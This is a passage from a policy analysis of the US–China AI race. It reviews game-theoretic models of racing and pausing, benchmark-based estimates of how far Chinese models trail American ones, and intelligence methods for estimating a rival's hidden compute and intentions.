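Their race takes place over many periods. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about the technology, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The most capable version is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. Each state can always see the other's level.

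Waiting is attractive in this model because knowledge makes the technology safer, but when a state that is behind waits, it gives the leader time to reach the third level and win. Whether the laggard waits depends on enmity and on how good its own technology is. It holds back if enmity is moderate, or if it is so far behind that even a reckless attempt would probably fail, and the danger then rises only if it catches up. It gambles if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to have a real chance. The risk of a shared disaster then falls when the laggard draws level, because it no longer has to cut corners to stay in the race.

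This result complicates the case for widening the lead. If China is capable, hostile and a little behind, pushing it slightly further back might make it more willing to gamble, while pushing it much further back would make it give up. Stafford and colleagues do not say how many months separate the two cases, and the three levels of knowledge in their model do not translate into months.

They also find that safety research can raise the chance of disaster. In one of their numerical examples, enmity is low and one state is ahead. If the most capable version carries a disaster risk of more than about 20 per cent each time a state uses it, neither state uses it at any stage of the race. If research brings that risk below about 17 per cent, both states use it whenever they can, and the overall chance of disaster goes up. Further improvements then bring the overall chance down again. A pause that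 made AI systems somewhat safer could raise the overall risk in the same way, by encouraging the leader to use them, and the rival too if it learned the same techniques.

### Seeing a rival stop

The models above concern what each side knows about the other's capability, but a government considering a pause also needs to know whether the rival would notice and follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this in *Racing to Ruin* with two competing firms. Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it permanently stops. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its competitor's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end all profits for both, and this risk may grow as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

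If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point in every equilibrium. At the latest, it ends at the point where a firm would no longer want to advance even if its competitor stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its competitor will see it stop and will stop too, because the competitor faces the same danger for too little gain.

Slow detection can remove this safeguard. Suppose a firm learns only after a delay that its competitor has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the disaster. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both stop still exist.

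In one version of the model, profits grow at rate α with a firm's own technology and fall at rate β with its competitor's, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per period and firms discount the future at rate r. Endless racing is then an equilibrium whenever the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (r × α).

With α at 0.5, β at 0.25, r at 0.1 and λ at 1, the limit is 15 periods. Lowering λ to 0.55 reduces it to 6. Firms can tolerate slower detection when the technology is more dangerous, because racing to the end is then less attractive than the chance that the other firm will notice and follow.

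Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm doubt whether its competitor is rational. An irrational competitor never stops, whatever it sees. If firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium is an endless race. With intermediate trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are equilibria. With high trust, immediate stopping is still an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms race forever is limited and falls quickly as trust increases.

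Faster detection can at first make stopping harder. Suppose that two firms are both supposed to stop today. Each could keep going until it learns that the other has stopped. When news is slow, a firm risks disaster for longer while it waits. Faster news reduces that risk, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. If news becomes faster still, a firm loses little by stopping first, because a rational competitor will follow almost at once.

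With the same numbers as before and λ at 1, firms that put the chance of facing a rational competitor at about 8 per cent can agree to stop together if the average detection delay is 3 periods. If the delay shortens to 1 period, neither firm stops in any equilibrium. Stopping becomes possible again once the delay is below about 0.6 periods. If firms put the chance of facing a rational competitor below roughly 5 per cent, no speed of detection makes stopping possible.

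These levels of trust are low because disaster in the example is so likely that stopping is worthwhile even if the rival probably won't stop. They are not estimates of how far Washington needs to trust Beijing, but the example does suggest that a modest improvement in monitoring might not make a joint pause easier. Each government's view of the other also matters. Chinese officials who hear an American president dismiss warnings about AI as a conspiracy have some reason to see the United States as the type that never stops.

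### Progress that the rival cannot see

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) drops the assumption that stopping is permanent. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to the maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed g, between zero and the firms' maximum. There is no danger while the stronger firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or grows as the gap widens. In this model, pacing means advancing at the same speed as the threshold.

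The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to outrun the threshold. This danger is measured by an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing worth as much as it is under the actual rate, which may rise. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. Between the two limits, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which favors pacing.

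In the equilibrium that supports pacing, a leader that holds back loses its lead. The firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader, if it has not gone too far beyond the threshold, waits for safety to catch up and lets its competitor draw level. Both then advance together at the speed of safety progress.

Fudenberg and Koh then add deployment lag. A firm's internal progress stays hidden, and affects neither profits nor risk, until the firm releases the model after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the delay before the other finds out. The other can respond by racing, but it never catches up. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when the delay is longer.

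The effect can be large. With α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3, a safety threshold that moves at half the maximum speed, and a constant risk of disaster above the threshold, the limits for the hazard are 0.5 and 1.0. By the paper's formula, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.9 if the deployment lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the lag can be at most about 0.09. At 1.0 or more, firms can sustain pacing at any lag, because cheating is unprofitable even if nobody notices.

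Hidden progress therefore does the most harm when the danger is real but moderate. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by admitting outside evaluators like those in Amodei's plan. His evaluators, however, would work in American companies and would not report on Chinese ones. The model does not cover whether a government can detect a foreign rival's unreleased systems, which depends on intelligence gathering.

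### Why the models disagree

Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is safest, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress threatens restraint. The two findings concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses once, so it can use information about its rival only to decide how many corners to cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose repeatedly and can respond to what they learn, and expecting a response from their rivals keeps them from racing. Evidence that a Chinese model is nearly as good as an American one could push American companies to hurry, whereas evidence that a Chinese company has slowed its training could help them slow down too. A government that wants the option of a joint pause needs the second kind of evidence more.

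The models disagree about close races for a similar reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each state's capability at the start, so a state that is behind can compensate only by taking risks, and risk-taking is most rewarding when the states are level. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind can also learn and catch up, and the danger is greatest when it expects the leader to win before it can catch up.

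Several of these results also depend on the kind of danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping development removes the risk entirely. Fudenberg and Koh show that if existing systems remain dangerous after development stops, firms care about how much extra risk the next advance would bring, and the risk they already live with does little to restrain them. A high but constant risk would not stop the race at all, since a firm likely to face disaster anyway has little to protect. This matters for AI because a pause on new models would leave the present ones in use.

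In both papers, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that want profits, and they suggest only in footnotes that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Unlike these firms, a government would count the lives lost in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took such losses into account. But a government may also see a small lead as the key to lasting military power, which would be like a very high α in the model. A higher α raises both limits and makes racing more likely. The balance between these two effects depends on W, the loss from a rival's safe win.

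The model by Roussel and colleagues offers the most direct argument that self-interest can favour a moratorium, since a state that fears a catastrophe enough will pause without needing to trust its rival. This corresponds to the high-hazard case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The conclusion in both models depends on the two sides agreeing on the size of the danger and knowing that they agree. In either model, a government that thought the danger was small would race, and a rival that suspected this would have less reason to wait.

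In the basic form of all these models, the follower also makes progress only through its own work, so the leader can't slow the follower by slowing down or speed it up by publishing its methods or letting them leak.

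## How far behind China's AI models are

Nobody can observe the gap directly, so analysts estimate it by testing the models that each country has released. Published estimates for 2026 range from about two to nine months. They differ mostly because analysts chose different tests and counted from different dates.

### Turning test scores into months

To measure the gap, analysts run many models on the same benchmarks (standard tests, such as sets of programming tasks or science questions) and combine the results into one score for each model. The gap is the time since the release of the first American model that scored at least as high as the best Chinese one.

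Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index of AI models' capabilities. On 25 July 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.26. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.76 and had come out on 16 April, so the gap on the day of Alibaba's release was 100 days. Chinese companies released several more strong models that autumn, but by 1 December none had reached o3's score, and the gap had grown to seven and a half months. The gap is usually small on the day a Chinese company launches a new flagship, and it then grows until the next launch.

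Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. (The three-month gap in the example is below this range, so Epoch AI's matching rule must differ slightly from the simple one used here.) Every model at the top of the index over that period was American.

The scores are also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.60, but Epoch AI's margin of error puts the score between about 141 and 147. A score at the bottom of that range would match American models from the previous winter, leaving DeepSeek-V3.2 ten months or more behind, while a score at the top would match American models from the summer, leaving it about five months behind.

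Epoch AI also reports gaps in index points, which can give a different impression. In May 2026, it put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points takes nearly seven months.

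Counting the months since an American model first reached a Chinese model's score can give a smaller gap than converting the score difference into months of average progress, because the best American score rises in jumps. Suppose that score rises from 150 to 158 in April, and a Chinese model reaches 151 in May. The first American model to reach 151 is a month old, but the Chinese model is seven points below it, or six months of average progress.

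Both measures show how long ago the United States had China's present capability. A government considering a pause needs to know how long China would take to reach America's present capability, which is the same length of time only if China now advances as fast as the United States did. A rival that is 8 points behind needs about seven months to reach today's frontier at 14 points a year, but almost ten months at 10 points a year.

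### The main measurements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests Chinese models itself. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber attacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model's capability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

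1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then rescales the results so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

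In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a newer Chinese model, released in June. The model's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Based on release dates, the gap was about six months overall and four months in cyber capability.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only cyber capability, using 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it on the short tasks, but on the networks it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it had fewer of those tests, and because a model that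 stalls in a long attack may have lost track of its plan rather than lacked cyber skill.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places DeepSeek V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on AISI's short tasks, which would put it five to eight months behind. AISI itself calls the model comparable to Opus 4.5.

Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch AI put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article's headline figure of nine months is a projection of the possible gap if American companies made it harder for Chinese developers to train on their models' outputs. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the end of 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

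| Source | Date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 onwards | Chinese and American models on a combined index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on the same index | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, similar benchmarks | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
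| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | November 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Projection if copying from American models becomes harder | Up to 9 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | About 6.5 months |

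### Developers' own tests and private ones

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public. For example, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was about two months behind American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own tests. CAISI had fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark, so a faulty test setup is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results.

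The difference is clearest in software engineering. GLM-5.2 solved 75 per cent of a well-known public set of programming problems, and GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. A model that saw a public test's problems in training can score well without being able to solve similar new problems, and analysts who rely on public tests will then underestimate the American lead.

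American companies have the same incentive. SPAR, a research project that compared 194 published scores with independent checks, found that developers' own figures were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. Comparing self-reported scores could therefore give roughly the right gap on average but be badly wrong about a particular model, as with DeepSeek V4. SPAR also found that the measured gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

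The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, said that Kimi K3 had practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model.

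Government testers found a much larger difference in cyber capability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, whereas those models did so on an average of 20. The assessment was preliminary, used few tests, and did not estimate the gap in months.

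### Scores that bunch together

Some widely quoted gaps are percentages, which can shrink without the weaker model catching up. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found that the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench benchmark in October 2026, compared with 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. In late November, the best Chinese model was 28 per cent behind on another combined index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 47 points to 65. This gap was larger partly because of newer American models and partly because the index had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did worse.

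When most models can do nearly everything in a test, their scores bunch near the top. Every model in CAISI's table for GLM-5.2 scored at least 95 per cent on all three mathematics tests, so those scores are almost no help in judging which model is ahead. Businessweek had seven models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of them got everything working. The main difference was cost, at about 12 dollars for Kimi K3 and 49 dollars for Claude Fable 5. For a business that needs such a website, the gap in ability is close to zero, but such easy tasks don't measure the gap that matters to a government worried about AI that can do research.

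Another common figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports Stanford's finding that the gap there was 2.7 per cent in March 2026, with 1,503 points for the best American model and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means a 56 per cent chance that a person prefers the American answer. That is a small lead in user preference, and a government can learn little from it about which model could carry out a long research project.

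### Which skills the tests cover

Chinese models come closest on questions with short answers and fall further behind when a model has to act on its own for a long time. CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model scored 89.3 per cent to GPT-5's 89.8 on a broad test of academic knowledge, and 40 per cent to GPT-5's 73.5 on a set of hacking challenges.

In ChinaTalk's view, however, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps, because Chinese developers can train on the code and actions of American models. Test results from the summer of 2026 partly support this view. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber work than overall, but it did no better on PortBench than DeepSeek V4 had two months earlier. An average across skills is therefore an uncertain guide to how far behind China is in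 the work that matters most for recursive self-improvement, mainly software engineering and research.

CAISI's result also depends on its choice to weight every field equally, which makes mathematics tests that every model passes count as much as software tests on which the models still differ. A government that cares most about AI systems building their successors would have reason to give software more weight.

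### Open-weight and closed models

AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Chinese companies have built most of the strongest open-weight models, so the two comparisons usually give similar results, but they could differ if a Chinese company kept its best model closed. In Epoch AI's 2025 scores, Alibaba's open Qwen3 model and its closed Qwen3-Max were almost equal, at 145.26 and 145.28. The four-month figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* is Mozilla's estimate from September 2026, which also leaves out closed Chinese models.

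AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them. Small choices in testing can affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the instructions that its developer, Z.ai, recommends, the scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent.

### Release dates and internal models

Nearly all of these figures count from the day a company released its model. If American companies keep a finished model for some months before releasing it, and Chinese companies release theirs sooner, the real lead is longer than the public one. In symbols,

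internal gap = public gap + h_US − h_CN,

where h_US and h_CN are the two countries' deployment lags in months.

ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead, based on its own judgment. It says that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The adjustment would raise Epoch AI's average from seven months to nine.

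Epoch AI's dates for o3 show how much a measured lag can depend on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it almost four months later. Alibaba's Qwen3 was seven months behind the announcement but only a little over three months behind the release. OpenAI may have improved o3 in the meantime, so the true lag could lie between those figures. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the two dates in the same table are only 19 days apart.

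The correction would shrink or reverse if Chinese developers were holding back strong models of their own.

### How officials and executives use the figures

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued against slowing down because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." 80,000 Hours quotes him and reports a similar gap of six and a half months, but argues that the United States could slow down because China's progress depends on American chips and models. They disagree mainly about how a slowdown would affect the gap.

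DeepSeek said its V4 model trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. CFR considered this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month lead. DeepSeek had reason to make its model look strong to customers, yet it conceded a longer gap than the two months its chosen benchmarks suggested. A few weeks later, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. He was concerned about how long companies would have to prepare before anyone could download a model with today's strongest hacking abilities.

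All these ranges include six months. People can cite "only six months" as a reason to race or to fix vulnerable software. A listener who remembers the low end of one range and the high end of another could conclude that the gap had tripled.

### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2024

SPAR finds that China's lag has narrowed substantially since 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the gap between open and closed models shrank over two years to 4 to 8 months. In cyber work, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

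Evidence from the past year is mixed on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from about eight months for DeepSeek V4 in the spring to about six for GLM-5.2 in the summer. CFR thought in the spring that the gap might be widening, and Epoch AI's autumn comparison gave six to seven months, close to its long-run average. Each new flagship model from either country moves the estimate by a month or more, so a change between two measurements a few months apart is weak evidence of a trend.

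The gap in capability may also have widened while the gap in months stayed the same. The frontier has recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a seven-month gap equals about eight points. Models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, have gained only 6 points a year. At that rate, a seven-month gap would equal three and a half points.

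AISI warns that the four months GLM-5.2 took to match Opus 4.6 do not show how long a Chinese developer will take to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched American models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen.

### A defensible range

The best-supported estimate is that China's released AI models trail American ones by six to eight months in general capability at the end of 2026. Nearly all independent measurements fall between four and nine months. In cyber work, the gap is more likely four to seven months. Counting the models that American companies hold internally would raise the general estimate to perhaps eight to ten months, but the evidence for that is weaker.

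A three-month pause is shorter than every gap in the table, so China would be unlikely to take the lead during it if the released models are a fair guide. A six-month pause is longer than some of the measured gaps and shorter than others, so whether the lead would outlast it depends on whether the true gap is five months or eight.

The range describes the best model each country has released, at both countries' current pace. It does not cover any unreleased system held by a Chinese company or the Chinese military, how many copies of a model a country can run, how well its armed forces or companies use it, or how fast China would advance if American companies slowed down.

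## Estimating what a rival keeps hidden

To estimate what unreleased Chinese models can do, an intelligence service has to rely on the inputs to an AI programme, mainly chips, buildings and people, and on whatever it can learn from inside the programme. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says that the American and Chinese governments and their AI companies have little reason to disclose their progress or difficulties. It cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which in January 2025 showed that the gap between American and Chinese AI was much narrower than many analysts had expected.

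### Counting the chips

Analysts start by counting chips because they are physical goods that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. They estimate how many chips of each type the rival can use, multiply by that type's performance and add up the results. Chinese companies get chips, or access to them, in four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

Legal chip purchases are the easiest to track because they appear in company accounts and customs records. The United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, to China in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies not to buy them yet, to protect the Chinese chip industry. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for gaming and design. Sales records show where these cards went, but not whether the buyers use them for games or AI models.

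Analysts estimate China's chip output from the number of silicon wafers its factories process, the number of chips that fit on each wafer and the share of chips that work (the yield). Manufacturers guard their yields closely, and if analysts assume a yield of 20 per cent when it is really 40, actual output will be twice their estimate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, Huawei's best chips relied on wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had lower yields and worse performance. AI chips are of little use without very fast memory, which China cannot make in sufficient quantity, so analysts can also check their estimates against the memory supply. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips and depended on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

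Smuggled chips are harder to count because the cases investigators uncover give only a minimum. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth, and in one case smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Trade statistics can give a rough idea of the scale. After Malaysia, under American pressure, began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

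Renting chips abroad is the largest channel, and a count of hardware inside China misses it. Tencent rents top chips from the American company Oracle, ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and most of the remaining rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Customs records and internet traffic would probably have shown little of this, but the data centre's customer records would have shown that someone was using the servers.

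### Buildings, people and secrets

Large data centres are difficult to hide from satellites. Analysts can look for new substations and power lines, rows of cooling equipment and waste heat. A current AI chip, together with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws very roughly one to two kilowatts, so a site with a 100-megawatt supply could run about 50,000 to 100,000 of them. This is an upper limit, because the building may be half empty or may serve ordinary cloud customers. Satellites cannot directly show the software, and a developer that spread its work over many smaller sites would be harder to notice.

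Job advertisements, tenders, research papers and staff moves can help show what a site is for by linking it to a particular company or ministry. A drop in published research can also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb project because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. But companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons, so a Chinese laboratory that publishes less may just be protecting its products.

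The intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) used open material to compare China and the United States on funding, regulation, talent, the spread of AI through the economy, model performance and compute. It found that China trailed or did not clearly lead in each area, and judged that Chinese generative models were probably three to six months behind. It based that last figure on the performance of public models, so the method adds context to the test results but cannot reveal a secret system.

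Only human sources and intercepted communications can give direct evidence of a hidden model's abilities, such as internal test scores or a message about a failed training run, but they are also the least dependable evidence to plan around. An intelligence service may have no source in the right team, and the few people who know the results may never discuss them on a network the service can intercept. A source may repeat what managers tell their superiors to win funding, and a rival that suspects surveillance can plant false information. These reports are most useful when analysts can check them against evidence about the rival's chips and buildings. For example, if a source says a laboratory has trained a model ten times larger than any before it, analysts can check whether the rival has a site capable of training it.

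### What a miscount does to the lead

Once analysts have a figure for compute, they need to turn it into a likely capability. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Judging from how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings. If the relation is log-linear, meaning that every doubling adds the same number of months, each is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months, and

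lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂(R),

where R is American compute divided by Chinese compute.

Tests show a lead of about seven months, not 13. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or half of the 13-month lead. The table shows the effect of miscounting Chinese compute, first if distillation always recovers 6.5 months and then if it always recovers half the lead.

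| True Chinese compute | R | Lead from compute (months) | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimate | 32 | 16.25 | 9.75 | 8.1 |
| As estimated | 16 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Twice the estimate | 8 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| Four times the estimate | 4 | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

If the estimate of China's compute is off by a factor of two, the lead from compute shifts by about three months in either direction. That is enough to change the answer for a government considering a six-month pause, because the lead just outlasts the pause if the estimate is right, but China overtakes during the pause in both versions if it has twice the estimated compute.

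To make an error that large, analysts would have to miss as much compute as they have counted. A mistake about a single channel usually has a smaller effect. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese compute by the end of 2027. If the other third is Chinese-made and the true amount is twice what analysts estimate, total compute is a third higher than they think, and the lead from compute is about 1.3 months shorter. A wrong guess about SMIC's yield therefore matters less than missing a large amount of rented capacity.

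Test results can partly check the count, but they fit more than one explanation. The relation gives the measured lead of 6.5 months if China has a sixteenth of American compute and distils heavily, but also if it has a quarter and does not distil at all. To tell these apart, analysts need separate evidence on distillation, such as records of how many questions Chinese companies have sent to American models. The difference matters for a pause because hidden chips would stay useful after the leader stopped, while copying would not.

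The figure of 3.25 months per doubling is uncertain. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability may fall by 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how one averages the data. If a follower benefits from these improvements as soon as the leader does, then with a sixteenth of the leader's compute it would reach the leader's present capability after 12 months at the lower rate and about eight at the higher one. Each doubling of compute would therefore be worth three months at the lower rate and about two at the higher. Relaxing some assumptions behind such estimates could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. An intelligence service could therefore count every chip in China correctly and still misjudge the lead by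 several months.

### Better algorithms and stolen models

Algorithmic advances are the biggest gap in an estimate built on hardware. If a Chinese company discovered a training method that needed a quarter of the usual compute, it would be as if the company had four times as many chips. Under the relation above, that is worth 6.5 months, and the company would not need to buy or build anything that a satellite or a customs officer could see.

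ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies are generally ahead in such methods. It cites Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find software improvements faster, since companies with more compute can run more experiments. Chinese developers have made important discoveries about efficiency, but American companies have made many more, and Chinese discoveries reach American companies too. This makes a large secret Chinese lead in algorithms unlikely, though a single discovery could still be an exception.

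The more common problem for analysts is that the leader's methods spread to the follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct a rival's advance from public hints. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several other companies released reasoning models soon after OpenAI released its first. Estimates based on chips alone will tend to put the follower too far behind unless analysts allow for this spread of methods.

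Theft could remove the American lead in a day. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having trained it. A Chinese agency that stole the best American model would have its capability at once, however few chips China had, though it would still need compute to run many copies and to build a better successor. The Biden Administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain" the results of American AI work. Evidence of such a theft is more likely to be in the victim's computer logs than in anything the rival builds, so estimating China's position depends partly on how well American companies detect intruders and whether they tell the government.

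### Whether Beijing is trying to build superhuman AI

A capability estimate covers what China could do now. What it does next also depends on its intentions, which may not match its capabilities. Companies may build superhuman AI even if their state has no plan to, and a state determined to build it may lack the chips.

A state project could change the lead without adding any chips. Suppose four Chinese companies held equal amounts of compute and the government merged their programmes. If they worked together without friction, the project would have four times the compute of any one company, which is worth 6.5 months under the relation above. The risk that China overtakes during a pause therefore depends partly on whether Beijing is willing to pool the compute China already has.

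The best-known official claim about a race is a recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the national security effects of trade with China. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024), the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all areas of thought "and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". It also proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

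One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* searched the 793-page report for support and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending an American programme. The newsletter also found basic errors, including references to a nonexistent product, "ChatGPT-3", and pointed out that a system cannot both merely match people and surpass the best of them at everything. It compared Helberg's claim with the missile gap of the late 1950s.

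The commission did have evidence about AI more broadly. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, it cited AI's central place in China's military planning, China's heavy investment, and its larger number of research articles than the United States. This supports the claim that China is ambitious in AI, but it is weak evidence of a project to build AGI. The commissioners had also received classified briefings, and the commission can put material from these into a classified annex, so outsiders cannot rule out that they had seen stronger evidence. But when Axios (2025) asked about the proposal, commissioner Michael Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be first, an argument that does not depend on China having an AGI project.

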